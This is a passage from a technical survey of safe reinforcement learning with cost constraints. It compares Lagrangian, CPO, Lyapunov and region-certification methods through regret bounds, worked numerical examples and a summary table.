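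These results concern the policy the learner returns, not the policies it runs while learning. Liu and colleagues' algorithm is designed to underestimate costs to encourage exploration, so individual policies may exceed the limit, and the guarantee covers only their mixture. The algorithm also requires a great deal of computation. For the example above, their formula gives on the order of 10⁸ rounds of planning before each episode.

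### Staying within the limit from the first episode

If every policy used during learning must be safe, the loss of reward depends on how far the starting policy's expected cost is below the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies a learner that knows a baseline policy and an upper bound on its cost. With high probability, the learner must keep expected cost within the limit in every episode, even though the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes.

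Before each episode, the learner calculates a cautious upper bound w on the cost of the policy it wants to try. If w exceeds the limit d, the learner runs the baseline instead with probability

λ = (w − d)/(w − b)

where b is the upper bound on the baseline's cost. Suppose that d = 10 and w = 14. If b = 9, then λ = 0.8 and the learner can try the new policy in only one episode out of five. If b = 6, then λ = 0.5 and it can try the new policy in every other episode. A larger margin therefore allows faster learning.

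In both cases, every episode's expected cost is at most 10, but only when averaged over the random choice between the two policies. Once the learner has picked the new policy, that episode's expected cost may be as high as 14.

Let m be the baseline's known margin, d − b, and let T be the number of episodes. Regret is the total reward lost over those episodes compared with the best feasible policy. An earlier algorithm had a regret bound proportional to √T/m² for margins below 1, and Zuo and Stradi improved this to √T/m. Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a policy with a larger margin, without breaking the limit during the search. It finds one with a margin of at least ζ/2 and then uses that policy as the baseline. Its regret is of order

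√T/ζ + 1/(mζ)

With a million episodes, m = 0.1 and ζ = 5, and ignoring constants and the size of the problem, the older bound of √T/m gives 10,000 and the new one about 202. Zuo and Stradi proved that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve on this dependence on T, m and ζ, apart from logarithmic factors. A small starting margin therefore adds a one-time amount to the bound while the learner finds a safer policy. After that, the margin the problem allows matters more than the starting margin.

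Without a safe starting policy, the best available guarantee is a limit on the total violation. For this case, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* limits the total to the number of episodes in the initial search for a safe policy times the largest possible violation per episode, however long learning continues afterwards.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the expected cost at each step, so a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another. It allows violations during exploration, but their total grows more slowly than the number of episodes. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) also bounds total violation, but states that such a bound does not imply safety in each episode.

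### What happens when the safety margin is too large

In a Lagrangian method, the starting multiplier sets the initial level of caution. Knowing ζ, the margin by which the safest policy satisfies the constraint, limits how high the multiplier needs to be. At the right multiplier, the safest policy can't have a higher Lagrangian value than the best feasible policy, so the multiplier is at most the difference in their rewards divided by ζ. If that difference is at most 100, the right multiplier is at most 10 when ζ = 10, but could be as high as 200 when ζ = 0.5.

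Starting the multiplier far above the right value wastes much of the training. With the earlier step size of 0.02 and a cost return 25 below the limit, the multiplier falls by 0.5 per update. If it starts at 1,000, as in one of the CPO paper's tests, it would take about 2,000 updates to reach 1.

Cheng and colleagues found that penalty settings between 0.5 and 2 worked best for an augmented Lagrangian on a button-pressing task. Lower values made training unstable, and much higher ones concentrated the policy on a narrow set of actions, which reduced exploration and performance.

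CPO's caution comes from its step size δ and from cost shaping. *LOCU* proves that, with exact gradients, a step that meets the linearised limit exceeds the true limit by at most κδ, where κ measures the curvature of the cost. The predicted gain in reward from an ordinary step is proportional to √δ. Dividing δ by 100 therefore divides this error bound by 100, but it also divides the predicted gain per update by 10, so the learner needs about ten times as many updates, each with a fresh batch of data.

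With cost shaping at γ = 0.995, an average predicted danger of 0.05 per step uses up a limit of 10, so even a policy with no actual accidents would only just meet the limit. If the danger model overestimates further and no policy can lower its predictions, CPO takes only recovery steps and stops optimizing reward.

In a Lyapunov method for a cost limit, by contrast, a smaller auxiliary budget ε means more caution. In the earlier example with an unused budget of 4, dividing by the maximum episode length instead of the average gave ε = 0.02. If episodes stay about 40 steps long, an update can use at most 0.8 of the 4 units. Each update therefore leaves at least 80% of the remaining gap to the limit, and at least about 11% of the original gap remains after ten updates. This slows learning but doesn't permanently lower the reward unless the updates stall. If the learner overestimates the budget,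 the policy can earn more reward only by risking a violation.

In methods that certify a region, the width of the confidence interval sets the margin. In the earlier example of a weak motor correcting a deviation, the method certified deviations up to 1.11 with an error bar of 0.05. With the same grid distance of 0.01, an error bar of 0.15 would reduce this limit to 0.61, and at 0.16 no state would pass the test. The learner would then have to stay in its initial safe set, even if a better controller existed outside it. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which kept costs low but earned little reward.

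In the table below, the guarantees and assumptions refer to the exact methods, while the rows on computation and data refer to typical implementations.

| | Lagrangian methods | CPO | Lyapunov methods for a cost limit | Lyapunov methods for stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The final policy, or a mixture of policies, meets the limit | Each ordinary update exceeds the limit by at most a known formula | Every policy meets the limit, with a bound on future cost from each state | With high probability, the system stays in a safe region while learning |
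| Main assumptions | Some policy is strictly below the limit; the learner solves each penalised problem well or changes the multiplier slowly | Exact costs and advantages; some policy in the trust region meets the predicted limit | Finitely many states and a known model | Smooth, deterministic dynamics and reliable error bars |
| Starting requirement | None | A feasible policy; otherwise recovery steps | A feasible policy, with unused budget if costs are to rise | A controller that is stable near the target |
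| Computation | One cost critic and one multiplier | Two conjugate gradient solves and a line search | A small linear programme at each sampled state, or a correction to each action | A grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
| Reuse of old data | Yes, with a suitable learner | No | Yes, but the limit becomes harder to meet | Yes, to improve the model |
| Main source of lost reward | A multiplier that stays too high | Small steps or too much cost shaping | A shrinking budget, which can stall improvement | Wide error bars, which shrink the certified region |
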